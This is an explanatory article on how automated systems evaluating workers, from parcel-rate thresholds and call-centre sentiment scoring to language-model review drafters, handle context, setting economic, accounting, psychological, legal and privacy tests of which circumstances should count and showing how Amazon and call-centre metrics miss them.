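# How AI systems that evaluate workers handle context, and who decides what counts

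## What does it mean for software to evaluate a worker?

An automated evaluator is software that scores, ranks or describes how well someone works, whether or not a human makes the final decision. Delivery firms, warehouses, call centres and offices use such software, and its output can affect pay, shifts, promotion and dismissal. For example, a courier might normally deliver 18 parcels an hour. One week the city closes two bridges, the courier has to take a longer route, and the rate falls to 14. The employer's minimum is 16, so the software puts a warning beside the courier's name. The rate is calculated correctly, but it does not show that the courier worked any worse than the week before.

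The parcel rate is a *performance signal*, a measurement an employer uses to infer how well someone worked. The closed bridges are part of the *context*, the facts about the worker, the task or the setting that are not in the measured output but may change what it implies about performance. A supervisor who had driven the same streets would probably have allowed for the closures.

Evaluation is one part of *algorithmic management*, the use of software for managers' tasks such as assigning, monitoring, evaluating and disciplining work. Wood (2024), in *Algorithmic Management*, traces the term to a 2015 paper by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues on Uber and Lyft, which used software to manage drivers who were not traditional employees. Researchers have since applied the term to warehouses, factories and shops. Wood also summarises a 2020 review in which Kellogg, Valentine and Christin divide algorithmic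 management into direction, evaluation and discipline, and describe evaluation as recording what workers do and rating it.

### Four kinds of evaluator

The software's inputs and outputs vary a good deal. Much of it is not AI in any ordinary sense, and a spreadsheet could generate the courier's warning.

| Kind | Input | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity metric with a threshold | Scans, log-ins, locations, times | A count or rate, set against a fixed limit | A pass or a warning |
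| Aggregated customer rating | Stars or survey answers | An average, often over recent jobs only | A score or a rank |
| Statistical model | Measured output and recorded conditions, or a recording of the work | A formula fitted to past data | An estimate, such as distance from expected output |
| Language model | Messages, project records, goals, earlier reviews | Generation of text from those records and a written instruction | A drafted review, a score, or both |

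An activity metric is the easiest to check. The courier delivered 560 parcels in 40 hours, or 14 an hour, and anyone with the log can repeat the calculation. But because it uses only parcels and hours, it can't account for the bridges.

Customer ratings bring in other people's judgement, but each customer sees only their own delivery. Suppose 50 customers rate the courier that week. Forty give five stars, and ten whose parcels came late give two. The average is 4.4, compared with 5 in a normal week. That average doesn't show whether the low ratings reflect lateness the courier caused, lateness the city caused, or dislike of the courier's manner.

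A statistical model can, in principle, make the separation. The simplest score is *y* − *ŷ*, where *y* is the actual output and *ŷ* is the output the model predicts under the recorded conditions. If the model has no data on road closures, it predicts the usual 18 parcels and the courier scores −4. If it has such data, and past closures have reduced couriers' output by about 3.5 parcels an hour, it predicts 14.5 and the courier scores −0.5. The courier's driving is the same in both cases, so the difference in score comes from which conditions someone chose to put into the model.

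A language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text, and it can process records that a formula has no input for. According to HRD's *The one thing AI feedback tools can't account for*, a growing number of products draw on the chat service Slack, project trackers and goal systems to draft summaries for performance reviews. Other tools use much less information. Fortune (2025) described a "feedback coach" at the consulting firm Accenture that helps employees write comments after they rate a colleague's work on a scale from "great work" to "needs improvement". Staff used it more than three million times in about nine months. If such a tool receives only a short rating, the paragraph it produces contains no more evidence about the colleague than the rating did, however detailed it looks. If the courier told the dispatcher about the bridges in a typed message, the model may have that message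 among its records, but it probably would not have a record of a phone call.

Employers also combine these kinds. A language model may draft a review from threshold warnings and star averages, and the review then omits whatever those figures left out.

### Scoring, recommending and deciding

The app can use the courier's figure of 14 parcels an hour in three ways. It is scoring if it only displays the figure, recommending if it proposes that the dispatcher issue a warning, and deciding if it cancels the courier's Saturday shift without anyone's approval. The quality of the evaluation is the same in all three cases, but the chance that somebody asks about the bridges before the courier loses money differs.

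Wood classifies systems by how much they involve a human manager. In "conditional" algorithmic management, managers step in when the system prompts them. A "high" system runs without needing them, and a "full" one gives them no way to intervene. Most documented cases are conditional, and ride-hailing platforms are rare examples of the "high" level. Managers are therefore more involved than the term "robot boss" suggests, but a manager who always follows the system's recommendation adds little. A 2018 study of Amazon by Briken and Taylor, which Wood cites, found that management there "consists of executing decisions based on data analytics".

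### Two errors, and why they pull against each other

An automated evaluator can get context wrong through a *missed circumstance*, a relevant fact that it either does not record or records and ignores. If no system at the delivery firm holds data on road closures, the firm has to collect some, but if its route planner already has the data and the scoring formula doesn't use it, the firm has to change the formula instead.

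The opposite error is an *irrelevant influence*, a fact that changes the evaluation although it should not. For example, a customer might take off two stars because of the courier's accent. Both definitions depend on first deciding which facts should count, and employers, workers and the law do not always agree.

Some call centre workers suspect the second error but have trouble proving it. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, studied British call centres in telecoms and finance. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of each agent's calls; software now analyses all of them, typically including the sentiment of the conversation. Some workers reported drops in their scores that nobody could explain. Managers and outside developers usually replied that the software analyses only the technical content of a call. Union representatives in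 eight call centres doubted this, and many suggested that the software may be sensitive to accents and may disadvantage neurodiverse staff. The study did not test the software, and workers who cannot see the scoring criteria cannot check these suspicions themselves. The representatives also said that sentiment-related scores can change variable pay by up to 40%.

More data is the obvious remedy when a system misses a worker's circumstances. CEPS's *Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, argues that workers have knowledge of the job that algorithms miss, and that systems therefore misjudge what good performance is. In HRD's *Should managers be using AI for difficult conversations?*, the head of AI transformation at The Predictive Index, which sells workplace assessments, makes a similar complaint about general-purpose chatbots. Such a tool,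 he or she says, "knows nothing about the person on the other side of the table". The point is reasonable, though the company has a commercial interest in making it.

Yet a record that tells the employer more about a person rarely contains only relevant facts. A location trail that proves the courier took a detour also shows a stop at a clinic. An absence record explains why someone's monthly total is low, but it also lets the employer hold *protected leave* against them, meaning absence, such as medical or parental leave, that the law forbids an employer to penalise. A firm that deletes names, absence codes and free-text notes removes several irrelevant influences, but it also loses the note about the bridges. Even then, the remaining fields can stand in for the deleted ones. A postcode, for example, carries information about traffic and, in many cities, about ethnicity.

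The conflict can sometimes be avoided. The city's own list of road closures contains nothing about the courier, so adding it to the formula reduces one error while barely increasing the other. The conflict is most severe when the circumstance is itself personal, such as illness, pregnancy or caring for a relative. It is also harder to manage in a language model than in a formula. The person writing a formula chooses each input and can give any of them a weight of zero, whereas giving a language model a folder of documents supplies everything in the folder. An instruction to disregard part of it may not fully work, so its effect has to be tested.

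### The human comparison

Whether an automated evaluator is good enough depends partly on what it replaces, which is usually a manager filling in a form. Managers' ratings have well-known faults, including *leniency*, the tendency to give higher ratings than the performance supports, and *centrality*, the tendency to cluster ratings near the middle of the scale. If five couriers' work deserves ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a lenient manager might give them 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, which raises the average from 3 to 4.2. A manager prone to centrality might give them 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, which keeps the average at 3 but rates the best courier a point too low and the worst a point too high.

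Managers have reasons to be lenient. A low rating can start a quarrel, cost a subordinate a raise or reflect badly on the manager who gave it, and few organisations punish managers for rating too kindly. Some employers make managers rank their staff or fit their ratings to a fixed distribution. This removes both tendencies, but a ranking does not show whether the person at the bottom is actually bad at the job.

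A threshold applies the same limit to everybody, which is a real argument in its favour, but it is hard to compare its accuracy with a manager's. Suppose the courier's manager rates the week of 14 parcels an hour 4 out of 5. The rating alone doesn't show whether the manager was lenient or made a fair allowance for the bridges. Telling these apart requires an independent measure of how well the courier worked. If that measure is the parcel count, every justified allowance will look like leniency, and the software will appear more accurate than the manager because it ignored the circumstances that the manager allowed for.

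Irrelevant factors influence managers' evaluations too. Textio, which sells AI writing software to HR departments, analysed more than 23,000 performance reviews from 250 American workplaces and found that nearly a third of women were described as opinionated, compared with 4% of men (Fortune, 2024). Counting words cannot establish that the men and women behaved alike, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by behaviour alone.

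### How common such systems are

Estimates of adoption differ widely, mostly because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. The main source for employers is *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, and its work on the subject is part of a programme that the German labour ministry supports. It counted a firm as an adopter if it had any of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. By that measure, 90% of firms in the United States were adopters, compared with 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain combined, and 40% in Japan. For evaluation tools alone, meaning those for setting targets, rewarding good work, sanctioning poor work and keeping leaderboards, the figures were 90%, 35% and 11%.

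Workers report a good deal less. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a survey together with the Commission's employment department. The polling firm Ipsos reached 70,316 people by mobile phone across all 27 EU states in late 2024 and early 2025. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, give these shares of EU workers:

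- 13% automatically receive points, prizes or stars for performance;
- 12% appear in an automatic ranking beside their colleagues;
- 7% could have shifts cancelled automatically if their rating falls too low, with a range from 1% in Finland to 16% in Spain;
- 4% get work through a system that uses online customer ratings.

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues attribute the gap between the two surveys to the OECD's much broader definition. The OECD also counts firms, while the Commission counts workers. A firm with one leaderboard in one department is an adopter to the OECD, even though most of its staff would answer no to the Commission's questions. Those questions also concerned systems that act with little or no human input, so workers might answer no if their manager reads a score and then decides, or if they have never heard of the score. A little over one in ten is the better guide to the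 share of European workers whom software ranks or rewards with hardly any human involvement, and about one in three is the better guide to the share of firms that own an evaluation tool.

Evaluation and monitoring are more common in some kinds of work than averages suggest. In the Commission's survey, automatic evaluation was most common among clerical workers, and finance, retail and hospitality were among the sectors with the highest levels. Pannini and Benassi's November 2025 survey of the British call centres had more than 700 participants, and 81.3% of the agents who answered worked under constant voice recording. Among people who do remote jobs through online platforms, three-quarters reported constant time tracking, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026), which drew on a survey by two EU agencies, Eurofound and the European Labour Authority.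 Such monitoring isn't itself evaluation, but it supplies the data that evaluation uses.

Figures on language models deserve more caution because they come mainly from companies with something to sell. Resume Builder, a website for job seekers, paid for an online poll of 1,342 American managers in June 2025. About six in ten used AI for decisions about the people who report to them. Of that group, 91% used it to assess performance, 78% used it to determine raises, and 21% let it decide without human input often or all the time. That last group is roughly 13% of all managers polled. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) pointed out that the data do not show how managers were using the tools. Organizing notes for a review and asking a chatbot who deserves promotion would both count as use.

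The figure is lower when the question is narrower. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reported that 33% of 1,000 managers surveyed by Headway had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. A similar survey a year earlier had found 41%, but two separate polls are weak evidence of a decline. In July 2026, the Predictive Index surveyed 399 managers and 208 business leaders. CIO Dive reported that 44% of the managers had entered employees' names and performance details into public AI tools, and that only 45% of organisations had a formal written policy on using AI in performance management. All three polls counted managers who admitted to using AI, so they don't show how many workers had reviews written by a language model.

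## Which circumstances should count in judging someone's work?

Courier A delivers 160 parcels in a shift, on a route where couriers average 150. Courier B delivers 180, on a route where they average 190. B leads by 20 on the raw count. Relative to the route averages, A is 10 above and B is 10 below, so A leads by 20. Both calculations are correct, so the ranking depends on whether the route counts.

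Most people would say that the route should count, perhaps because it affects the total, or because couriers do not choose their routes. In harder cases, these two reasons lead to different answers. Economists, accountants, psychologists, lawmakers and privacy scholars have each developed an idea of which facts belong in a judgement about a person, and each idea can serve as a test of relevance.

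### Informativeness

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered an employer who sees only the result of someone's work, not how hard they tried. The result, *x*, depends on luck and on the effort the worker chooses, *a*. Pay that ignores the result gives the worker little reason to try, but pay that follows the result lets bad luck reduce the worker's pay, and a cautious worker will want compensation for that risk. Holmström asked when a pay rule that uses both *x* and a second signal, *y*, which both sides can observe, can make both better off than a rule that uses *x* alone.

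It can do so exactly when *y* adds information about effort to what *x* already reveals. In symbols, *y* is useless if the joint probability of the two signals splits into

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*; *a*).

Effort appears only in *h*, which also depends on the result *x* but not on *y*. The result is then a *sufficient statistic* for effort, so anyone who knows it learns nothing more about effort from *y*. If the probability does not split this way, *y* is informative and belongs in the pay rule.

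Suppose that on an ordinary day a courier who works steadily has a 10% chance of finishing at 14 parcels an hour or fewer, and one who slacks has a 60% chance. The slacker is then six times as likely to have a low rate. With the bridges closed, suppose the chances rise to 80% and 90%. The ratio falls to about 1.1, so a low rate is almost no evidence of slacking. The closure counts because it changes what a low rate implies. On its own it is no evidence of effort, since the city closes bridges whoever is driving. The route average counts for the same reason, but a second scanner that only repeated the parcel count would add nothing.

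Holmström gives the example of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can fail because of a component he maintains or one he does not. If the employer can tell which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control. Similarly, farm workers should not be held responsible for a crop that a natural disaster destroyed.

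The test admits many signals, because any informative signal has some value, however noisy it is, if it costs nothing to collect and use. In lecture slides from Duke University (2025), this becomes the advice that an informative signal should "always be included" in a pay contract. That goes further than the original paper, in which Holmström pointed out that the theorem does not show how valuable a signal is, so a weak one may not be worth its cost. A firm that has limited itself to simple pay rules may also gain nothing from an informative signal. The proof also checks the worker's choice only against small changes in effort, a simplification that Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018) dropped when they revisited the principle in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*.

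### Control and blame

Management accountants use a simpler rule, the *controllability principle*. *Noncontrollable Costs and Responsibility Accounting* (1985) quotes Baiman's version, that an employer should evaluate people only on factors they control. Baiman added that people usually take these factors to be the outcomes a person affects.

The two versions differ because a courier affects the parcel count but does not fully control it. Under the looser version, 14 parcels an hour is a fair basis for evaluation despite the bridge closures. Under the stricter one, the firm must first remove the effect of the closures. Applied literally, the stricter version also rules out using the average of the other couriers on A's route, because A has no control over them. Yet without that average, nobody can tell whether 160 parcels is a good shift. Holmström's test allows the average because it helps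 to reveal A's own effort. The controllability principle is therefore better for limiting what a worker should answer for than for deciding which data an employer may consult.

A further problem with the looser version is that a measure can carry information about an employee's actions and still not be useful for evaluation. Schwartz, Spires and Young (2017) show this with numerical examples in *A teaching note on the controllability “Principle” and performance measurement*. It can happen when a measure is redundant. For example, the number of doorsteps a courier visits reflects effort, but it adds no information to the parcel count if every doorstep gets exactly one parcel.

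Neither version explains how anyone finds out what a worker controlled. Psychologists have studied how people reach such conclusions in practice. Kelley (1973), in *The processes of causal attribution*, proposed that people attribute an effect to the possible cause with which it varies over time. They draw on three comparisons, which for a slow courier would be these:

- Consensus: did other couriers on the same streets slow down too?
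- Distinctiveness: is this courier slow only on this route, or everywhere?
- Consistency: is the courier slow here every week, or only this week?

If everyone who crosses the river slowed down in the same week, the river crossing is the likely cause. If one courier is slow on every route in every week, the cause probably lies with the courier. An automated evaluator with a year of delivery logs could compare a courier's speed with that of colleagues, across routes and across weeks. But the logs might look identical for a courier who was ill for a week and one who was idle for a week, because both were slow on every route for that week only, while their colleagues were not.

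In 1971, Weiner and colleagues classified the possible causes as internal or external, and as stable or unstable. Ability was internal and stable, effort internal and unstable, task difficulty external and stable, and luck external and unstable. For a courier, these might be a good memory for streets, hurrying, a hilly route and a flat tyre. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, later acknowledged that the four causes fit these categories poorly. Ability can grow with learning, people often treat laziness as a permanent trait, and an employer can make a task easier.

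A more serious gap is that the original grid puts the exhausted courier in the same box as the idle one, because fatigue, mood and temporary effort are all internal and unstable. Psychologists added controllability as another dimension to separate such cases, since a person can decide to try harder but usually cannot decide to stop being tired.

With that addition, the theory separates two judgements that employers often treat as one. Stability affects what people expect to happen next, and controllability affects whether they blame anyone. A chronic illness is stable but beyond the worker's control, so an observer may expect the shortfall to recur and still think the worker blameless. Weiner reports evidence that people punish a lack of effort but respond to a lack of ability with pity rather than punishment. He also cites a survey by Averill in which people described times they had become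 angry. In 59% of the episodes, respondents considered the other person's act voluntary and unjustified, and in another 28% they thought it was an avoidable accident.

This evidence concerns how people assign blame and does not establish that they assign it correctly. Weiner notes that people tend to credit their successes to themselves and their failures to circumstances, so the courier's own account is probably biased in the courier's favor. Supervisors can be biased too. In an experiment for the US Army, reported in *Poor Performers*, Ilgen, Mitchell and Frederickson found that supervisors' responses to subordinates depended on how interdependent the two were as well as on the subordinate's performance. Using attribution as a test of relevance also means adopting the common view that people deserve blame only for what they could have done otherwise, which is a moral position that the psychology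 does not prove.

### Informative facts that an employer may not use

Under the tests so far, a fact that helps explain the work could count in judging it. Anti-discrimination and leave laws bar the use of some of these facts, however informative they are.

The EEOC, which enforces US federal law against employment discrimination, publishes guidance on leave under the Americans with Disabilities Act. One example in the guidance, which the website Corada reproduces, in effect describes a simple automated evaluator. A company compares its salespeople's results over a year and automatically dismisses anyone more than 25% below the median. One salesperson falls below that line because she took five months' leave, and the company dismisses her without considering the leave or working out her productivity for the months she worked. Under the guidance, this is retaliation and a denial of reasonable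 accommodation.

To illustrate the error, suppose the median is 120 sales a year and she made 10 a month for seven months. Her total of 70 is 42% below the median, far past the limit, even though her monthly rate equals the median rate.

Corada's *Granting leave as a reasonable accommodation* gives a similar example about appraisals. When a worker misses her production quotas during three months of disability leave, her supervisor should consider her output in the other months instead of rating her unsatisfactory. In another example, about redundancies, a company that dismisses everyone who missed more than four weeks in the past year may not count five weeks that an employee took for treatment of a disability.

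In the sales and appraisal examples, the employer needs the leave record to comply. Software without the leave dates would divide 70 sales by twelve months, which is the mistake the rule forbids. The employer may use the dates to correct the number of months but may not count the absence against the worker. A list of banned data fields therefore cannot express the rule, because whether a fact is allowed depends on how it is used.

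The rule also applies when the absence is informative. A courier who has hospital treatment every Friday will probably deliver fewer parcels next month than a colleague who does not, so a forecasting model that includes the treatment will be more accurate. The employer still may not hold protected leave against the courier. A fact is *informative* if it improves an inference about someone's work, and *permissible* if the employer may use it for the decision at hand. Many facts, such as the route average, are both. The Friday treatment is informative but impermissible as a reason to mark the courier down.

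Legal protection has limits. A mild cold may not be a disability, and other leave rules vary by country and employer. The examples above also concern time away from work, so they don't show how to judge a courier who comes in unwell and drives slowly.

Privacy raises the separate question of whether the information should reach the evaluator at all. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that privacy depends on the norms of the setting in which people share information. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of patients, who properly tell doctors about their health but have no reason to disclose their salaries. Such norms can also rule out a question at work that would be harmless between friends. As a first approximation, according to the lecture slides *Contextual integrity* (2025), an information flow passes the test of contextual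 integrity if and only if it conforms with the entrenched norms.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five features: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, its type, and the terms on which it is shared. Suppose a courier tells the dispatcher in confidence about a kidney condition so that the dispatcher can arrange cover. The courier is both subject and sender, the dispatcher is the recipient, the information is medical, and the terms are that it stays confidential. If the firm then copies the message into the records that a language model uses to draft reviews, both the recipient and the terms have changed, and the courier has grounds for complaint even if the draft is favorable.

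The case is harder when the information stays where it was. The personnel department may already hold the sick note and begin to use it for scoring, without changing any of the five features. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add the *use* of information as another feature, and that she is increasingly persuaded. Workplace scoring is a good argument for adding it, since employers hold so much data that they collected for payroll, safety or scheduling.

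Nissenbaum treats existing norms as open to revision and asks anyone judging a new practice to consider whose interests it serves, which ethical and political values it affects, and whether it supports the purposes of the setting. In medicine, patients who fear disclosure may lie to their doctors or stay away. Similarly, couriers at a depot who learn that sickness messages affect their scores may come in ill or invent another excuse, and the dispatcher then can't plan the week. The theory is weaker where people disagree about the norms of a setting, or where the norms were never fair. Nissenbaum concedes that critics may see entrenched practices as serving the powerful, which is a serious worry in workplaces, where the employer usually sets the practice.

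Two results in Holmström's paper reduce the conflict between information and privacy, although he did not write about privacy. First, under a continuity condition, whenever a detailed signal is valuable, a yes-or-no version of it is valuable too. A flag for "excused absence" can therefore partly replace a medical file. Second, an employer can seek the extra information only when a courier's result falls below some level, so couriers who meet the target never have to explain themselves. However, a courier who meets the target despite an obstacle then gets no credit for overcoming it.

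### One shortfall, three reasons

Suppose the average on a delivery route is 150 parcels a shift, or 750 over a five-shift week. One courier delivers 600 in a week, having lost one shift's worth of time. The courier may have been ill and stayed at home for a day, or may have spent those hours teaching a new colleague. Or the courier may have spent the time in small pieces on frail customers, carrying parcels indoors for them or reading them a delivery notice.

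| Test | Illness | Training a colleague | Time with frail customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Include the absence | Include the hours | Include the minutes, if both sides can see a record |
| Controllability | Allow for it | Allow for it if the dispatcher ordered it | No clear allowance, since the courier chose the pace |
| Attribution | No blame | No blame, since effort was not lacking | Depends on whether the observer thinks the care justified |
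| Discrimination and leave law | Allow for it if it is protected leave | Usually no rule | Usually no rule |
| Contextual integrity | Dates may reach the evaluator, the diagnosis should not | Little objection | Minutes may reach the evaluator, customers' health details should not |

For illness, the tests broadly lead to the same conclusion, that the courier should not be penalized for the lost day. Dividing 600 by four shifts gives 150, the route average. The tests differ on what the employer may know. A diagnosis might help show whether the absence was genuine or will recur, so it can pass the informativeness test, but under contextual integrity it stays out of the evaluator's records.

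The tests differ less on training, but training exposes a limit in the simplest model of incentives. Holmström's 1979 model includes only one kind of effort. A courier who trains a colleague has shifted effort to another task, which the firm may value more than the missing 150 parcels. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes how his work moved from narrow models of pay for performance towards employees with several tasks and firms that also rely on nonfinancial instruments. For such an employee, even a correct estimate of effort on parcels leaves out part of the job. If the score ignores training, couriers have a reason to refuse to train colleagues.

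People disagree most about the time spent with frail customers. The courier did not choose the customers but did choose how long to stay at each door. A strict accountant might count those minutes against the courier, while a customer's daughter might think them the best part of the week's work. An economist would worry about either extreme, because a score that gives no credit for the minutes encourages couriers to hurry away, and one that credits every claimed minute encourages them to linger or exaggerate. The privacy problem also changes, because the sensitive information is about the customer rather than the worker. A note that the customer at number 14 can no longer manage the stairs would explain the delay, but it would put that customer's health into the courier's personnel file. A code for "assisted delivery" would explain most of the delay without recording the customer's health.

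Better measurement does not resolve these disagreements. With perfect records, an evaluator could correctly predict 600 parcels a week for the courier who has treatment every Friday, and correctly report 150 per shift worked. A depot manager ordering vans needs the weekly figure, but a manager deciding on a bonus needs the figure per shift, at least where the leave is protected.

Which circumstances should count depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If the purpose is to predict future output, anything that will affect that output is relevant. If it is to set incentives, the relevant facts are those that help separate effort from luck. If it is to judge what a worker deserves, what the worker could control is relevant. Equal treatment requires an employer to disregard some facts even when they predict well, and privacy can keep a fact from the evaluator even when it would help the worker's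 case. An employer can test how accurate a model is for a chosen purpose, but can't use that test to choose the purpose.

### Whether a job description would settle it

An employer could reply that this problem is more ordinary than it sounds, because the parties can agree at the outset what the job is. If the description includes training, or carrying parcels indoors for people who need help, then that counts as work. The evaluator only has to measure the agreed duties.

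This is right in many cases. Suppose the courier's job description lists three duties: delivering parcels on the assigned route, training new couriers when the dispatcher asks, and helping customers who cannot carry a parcel inside. That nearly settles the training case. The firm can log the training hours and either leave them out of the parcel rate or score them separately. The agreement also specifies which results the firm wants effort to produce, which the informativeness test leaves open.

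The description is less useful for deciding how to count time spent helping frail customers. It establishes that helping them is part of the job, but not whether a visit should take three minutes or fifteen, or how many parcels that time is worth. A single score requires weights for each duty, and a list of duties doesn't include them. The software will apply weights anyway, because even a formula that counts only parcels gives helping customers a weight of zero.

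Illness is different again, because the agreement alone cannot settle how to treat it. A description with the wording "600 parcels is unacceptable for any reason" would not entitle an American employer to count protected disability leave against the courier. A duty to report absences also would not settle whether the dispatcher may pass the diagnosis to the review software.

Holmström observed that contracts between separate parties tend to specify what happens after strikes, accidents and natural disasters, but that contracts within firms rarely mention the information an employer will use to monitor the worker. He thought that employers should use such information anyway, and that concern for their reputation would make them honor the unwritten agreement. That was reasonable for a supervisor who knows the local streets and remembers events such as a flood, but a scoring formula follows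 an unwritten agreement only if someone writes it into the formula.

A more detailed agreement could supply some of what is missing, such as a fixed allowance for each assisted delivery and a flag for excused absence. It would need revision as the work changed, because its drafters could not foresee every problem, such as a closed bridge. Its fairness would also depend on who had the power to set the terms. If couriers must sign the description to get the job, their acceptance of the three-minute allowance is weak evidence that three minutes is enough.

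## How do monitoring scores miss circumstances that matter?

Even if a delivery firm and its couriers agree that scores should account for closed bridges, training and assisted deliveries, the scores can still omit them. The agreement changes a score only if somebody records the circumstance, interprets it correctly and includes it in the calculation. Most of the evidence about these failures comes from interviews with workers, supplemented in Amazon's case by company documents.

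### Facts that never enter the record

Amazon measures warehouse workers' performance mainly by their *rate*, the number of tasks they complete per hour, which software calculates from barcode scans. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research in three online communities of Amazon workers and on interviews with 16 of them. The interviewees distinguished direct work, such as picking and packing, from indirect work, such as restocking stations or clearing away empty containers. Only direct work produces scans, so the worker or a manager has to enter a code by hand for indirect work. One interviewee who trained colleagues said that without the code, the computer would show no work at all.

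A gap between a warehouse worker's scans could mean training, a broken scanner, a trip to the toilet or a rest, and the log alone doesn't show which. In 2024 Amazon told the US Senate's labour committee (HELP), whose majority staff were investigating injuries in the company's warehouses, that "unknown idle time" covers time when a worker is logged on but inactive. It also covers time logged off without a valid reason, once that adds up to 30 minutes. A worker with more than an hour of unknown idle time in a shift has "time off task" on record.

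In 2020, Amazon described a stricter rule, under which time off task began once five unplanned minutes passed between scans. The newer rule is more lenient about short interruptions, so some well-known complaints may be out of date. Cheon and Erickson's observations ran from 2020 to 2022, and their interviewees spoke of accounting for gaps of three to five minutes. Under both rules, however, a gap with no recorded reason counts as idleness until someone explains it.

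### Facts recorded as the worker's failure

Sometimes the system records what happened but counts it against the worker. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said that her tally of "misses" rose when a conveyor stopped. Another said that the software includes 15-minute breaks in the hours it uses to calculate a worker's rate. If a ten-hour shift includes half an hour of such breaks, a worker has to scan about 316 items an hour while working to show a rate of 300.

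Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026), in *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, report a similar problem with *adherence*, a measure of how closely a call centre worker keeps to a timetable. They interviewed 34 workers in 2022 and early 2023, 22 at BT and Teleperformance in the UK and 12 at Teleperformance in Greece. A BT adviser said that a call that overruns by a few minutes lowers the figure, although an adviser can't put the call off. If adherence were the share of a 420-minute day that goes to plan, four calls that each overrun by five minutes would reduce it to about 95%. An adviser with a 96% target would miss it by finishing those calls properly.

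The employer's own rules can also cause the delay. Another BT adviser knew nearly all the procedures by heart but still had to follow a mandatory script, which made calls longer even though managers wanted them shorter.

In early 2021 Amazon put Netradyne cameras in delivery vans at a Los Angeles depot. Vice's *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021) described a driver there whose camera announced "Maintain safe distance" whenever another car cut in front of him. The distance was too short, but he had not caused it. The data went to Amazon and affected his weekly evaluation and bonus. Other drivers complained of penalties for looking at a side mirror, or for stopping ahead of a stop sign at a blind junction. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, lists sudden braking, sipping water and a jostled phone among the events that contribute to drivers' weekly scores.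 Unless the formula accounts for the road ahead, a driver who brakes hard to avoid a child gets the same mark as one who wasn't paying attention.

Vice spoke to only six drivers and the owner of one delivery company, too few people to show how often the cameras err, and the software may have improved since. In November 2026, *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (Rosenblum, 2026) described drivers who were still fighting the monitoring. Amazon is also adding cameras in smart glasses that drivers will wear to photograph customers' homes, according to *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* (Constantin, 2026). The company denies that surveillance was ever the intent. The photographs might help a driver prove that a gate was locked, but they would also give an employer a new record for scoring the driver.

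### Absence counted as zero output

The choice of time period can produce the same kind of error. Over 60 working days, support worker A works every day and closes 120 customer requests for help. Support worker B is away for 30 of those days and closes 66 requests in the other 30.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Days worked | 60 | 30 |
| Tickets closed | 120 | 66 |
| Tickets per day worked | 2.0 | 2.2 |
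| Tickets per day, counting absent days as zero | 2.0 | 1.1 |

B is faster on the days worked, but a formula that divides by all 60 days gives B a score of 1.1. A cut-off of 1.5 then flags B and not A. The formula combines two quantities:

tickets ÷ days in period = (tickets ÷ days worked) × (days worked ÷ days in period)

B's score is B's pace (2.2) times B's attendance (0.5), or 1.1. To reach 1.5, B would have had to close 90 tickets in 30 days, which is three a day, or one and a half times A's rate. Even at B's pace, anyone who misses 20 or more of the 60 days falls below the cut-off. If the leave is protected, counting it this way repeats the mistake in the EEOC's example of the salesperson whose employer dismissed her after five months' leave.

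Dividing by days worked corrects that mistake but not others. Suppose B had been ill and recovered gradually, closing one ticket a day for the first 10 days back and 2.8 a day for the next 20. The total is still 66 and the average still 2.2. But a review at the end of those first 10 days would show an average of 1.0 and flag B, even though the formula no longer counts days of absence. The leave record gives only the dates B left and returned, so it does not show that B was still recovering.

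B's rate is also less certain than A's because it comes from fewer days. If the number of tickets varies randomly around a steady pace (a Poisson process), the standard error of each rate is the square root of the ticket count, divided by the days worked, which gives √120 ÷ 60 = 0.18 for A and √66 ÷ 30 = 0.27 for B. The standard error of the difference between them is about 0.33, larger than the difference itself, 0.2. So the figures are good evidence that B is above the cut-off, but not that B is faster than A. Over only five days, chance alone would put someone whose true pace is 2.2 below 1.5 about one time in seven.

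The work itself may have caused a worker's absence. In a national survey by the University of Illinois Chicago, 69% of Amazon warehouse workers said they had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion from the job, and 34% had done so three or more times (Fortune, 2023). The survey was online, and workers in pain may have been more likely to answer. But if a fast pace injures a worker and the formula counts the recovery days as zero, the worker then gets a low score for pace.

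### Different work under the same standard

A per-day rate also counts every ticket equally, though some take much longer than others. A former packer near St Louis told the Senate committee's staff that she had 37 seconds to pack a box, whether it held one item or 20 to 30. If scanning and packing each item takes two seconds, a box of 25 takes 50 seconds before taping. Large and small orders may even out over a shift, but not for a packer whose station gets mostly large ones.

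The employer may already have the data to correct a score that misses a worker's circumstances. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees, who had worked with inventory records, said the records could show that people picking from a particular aisle were 10% slower. A manager with that figure could compare those pickers only with one another, or lower their target by 10%.

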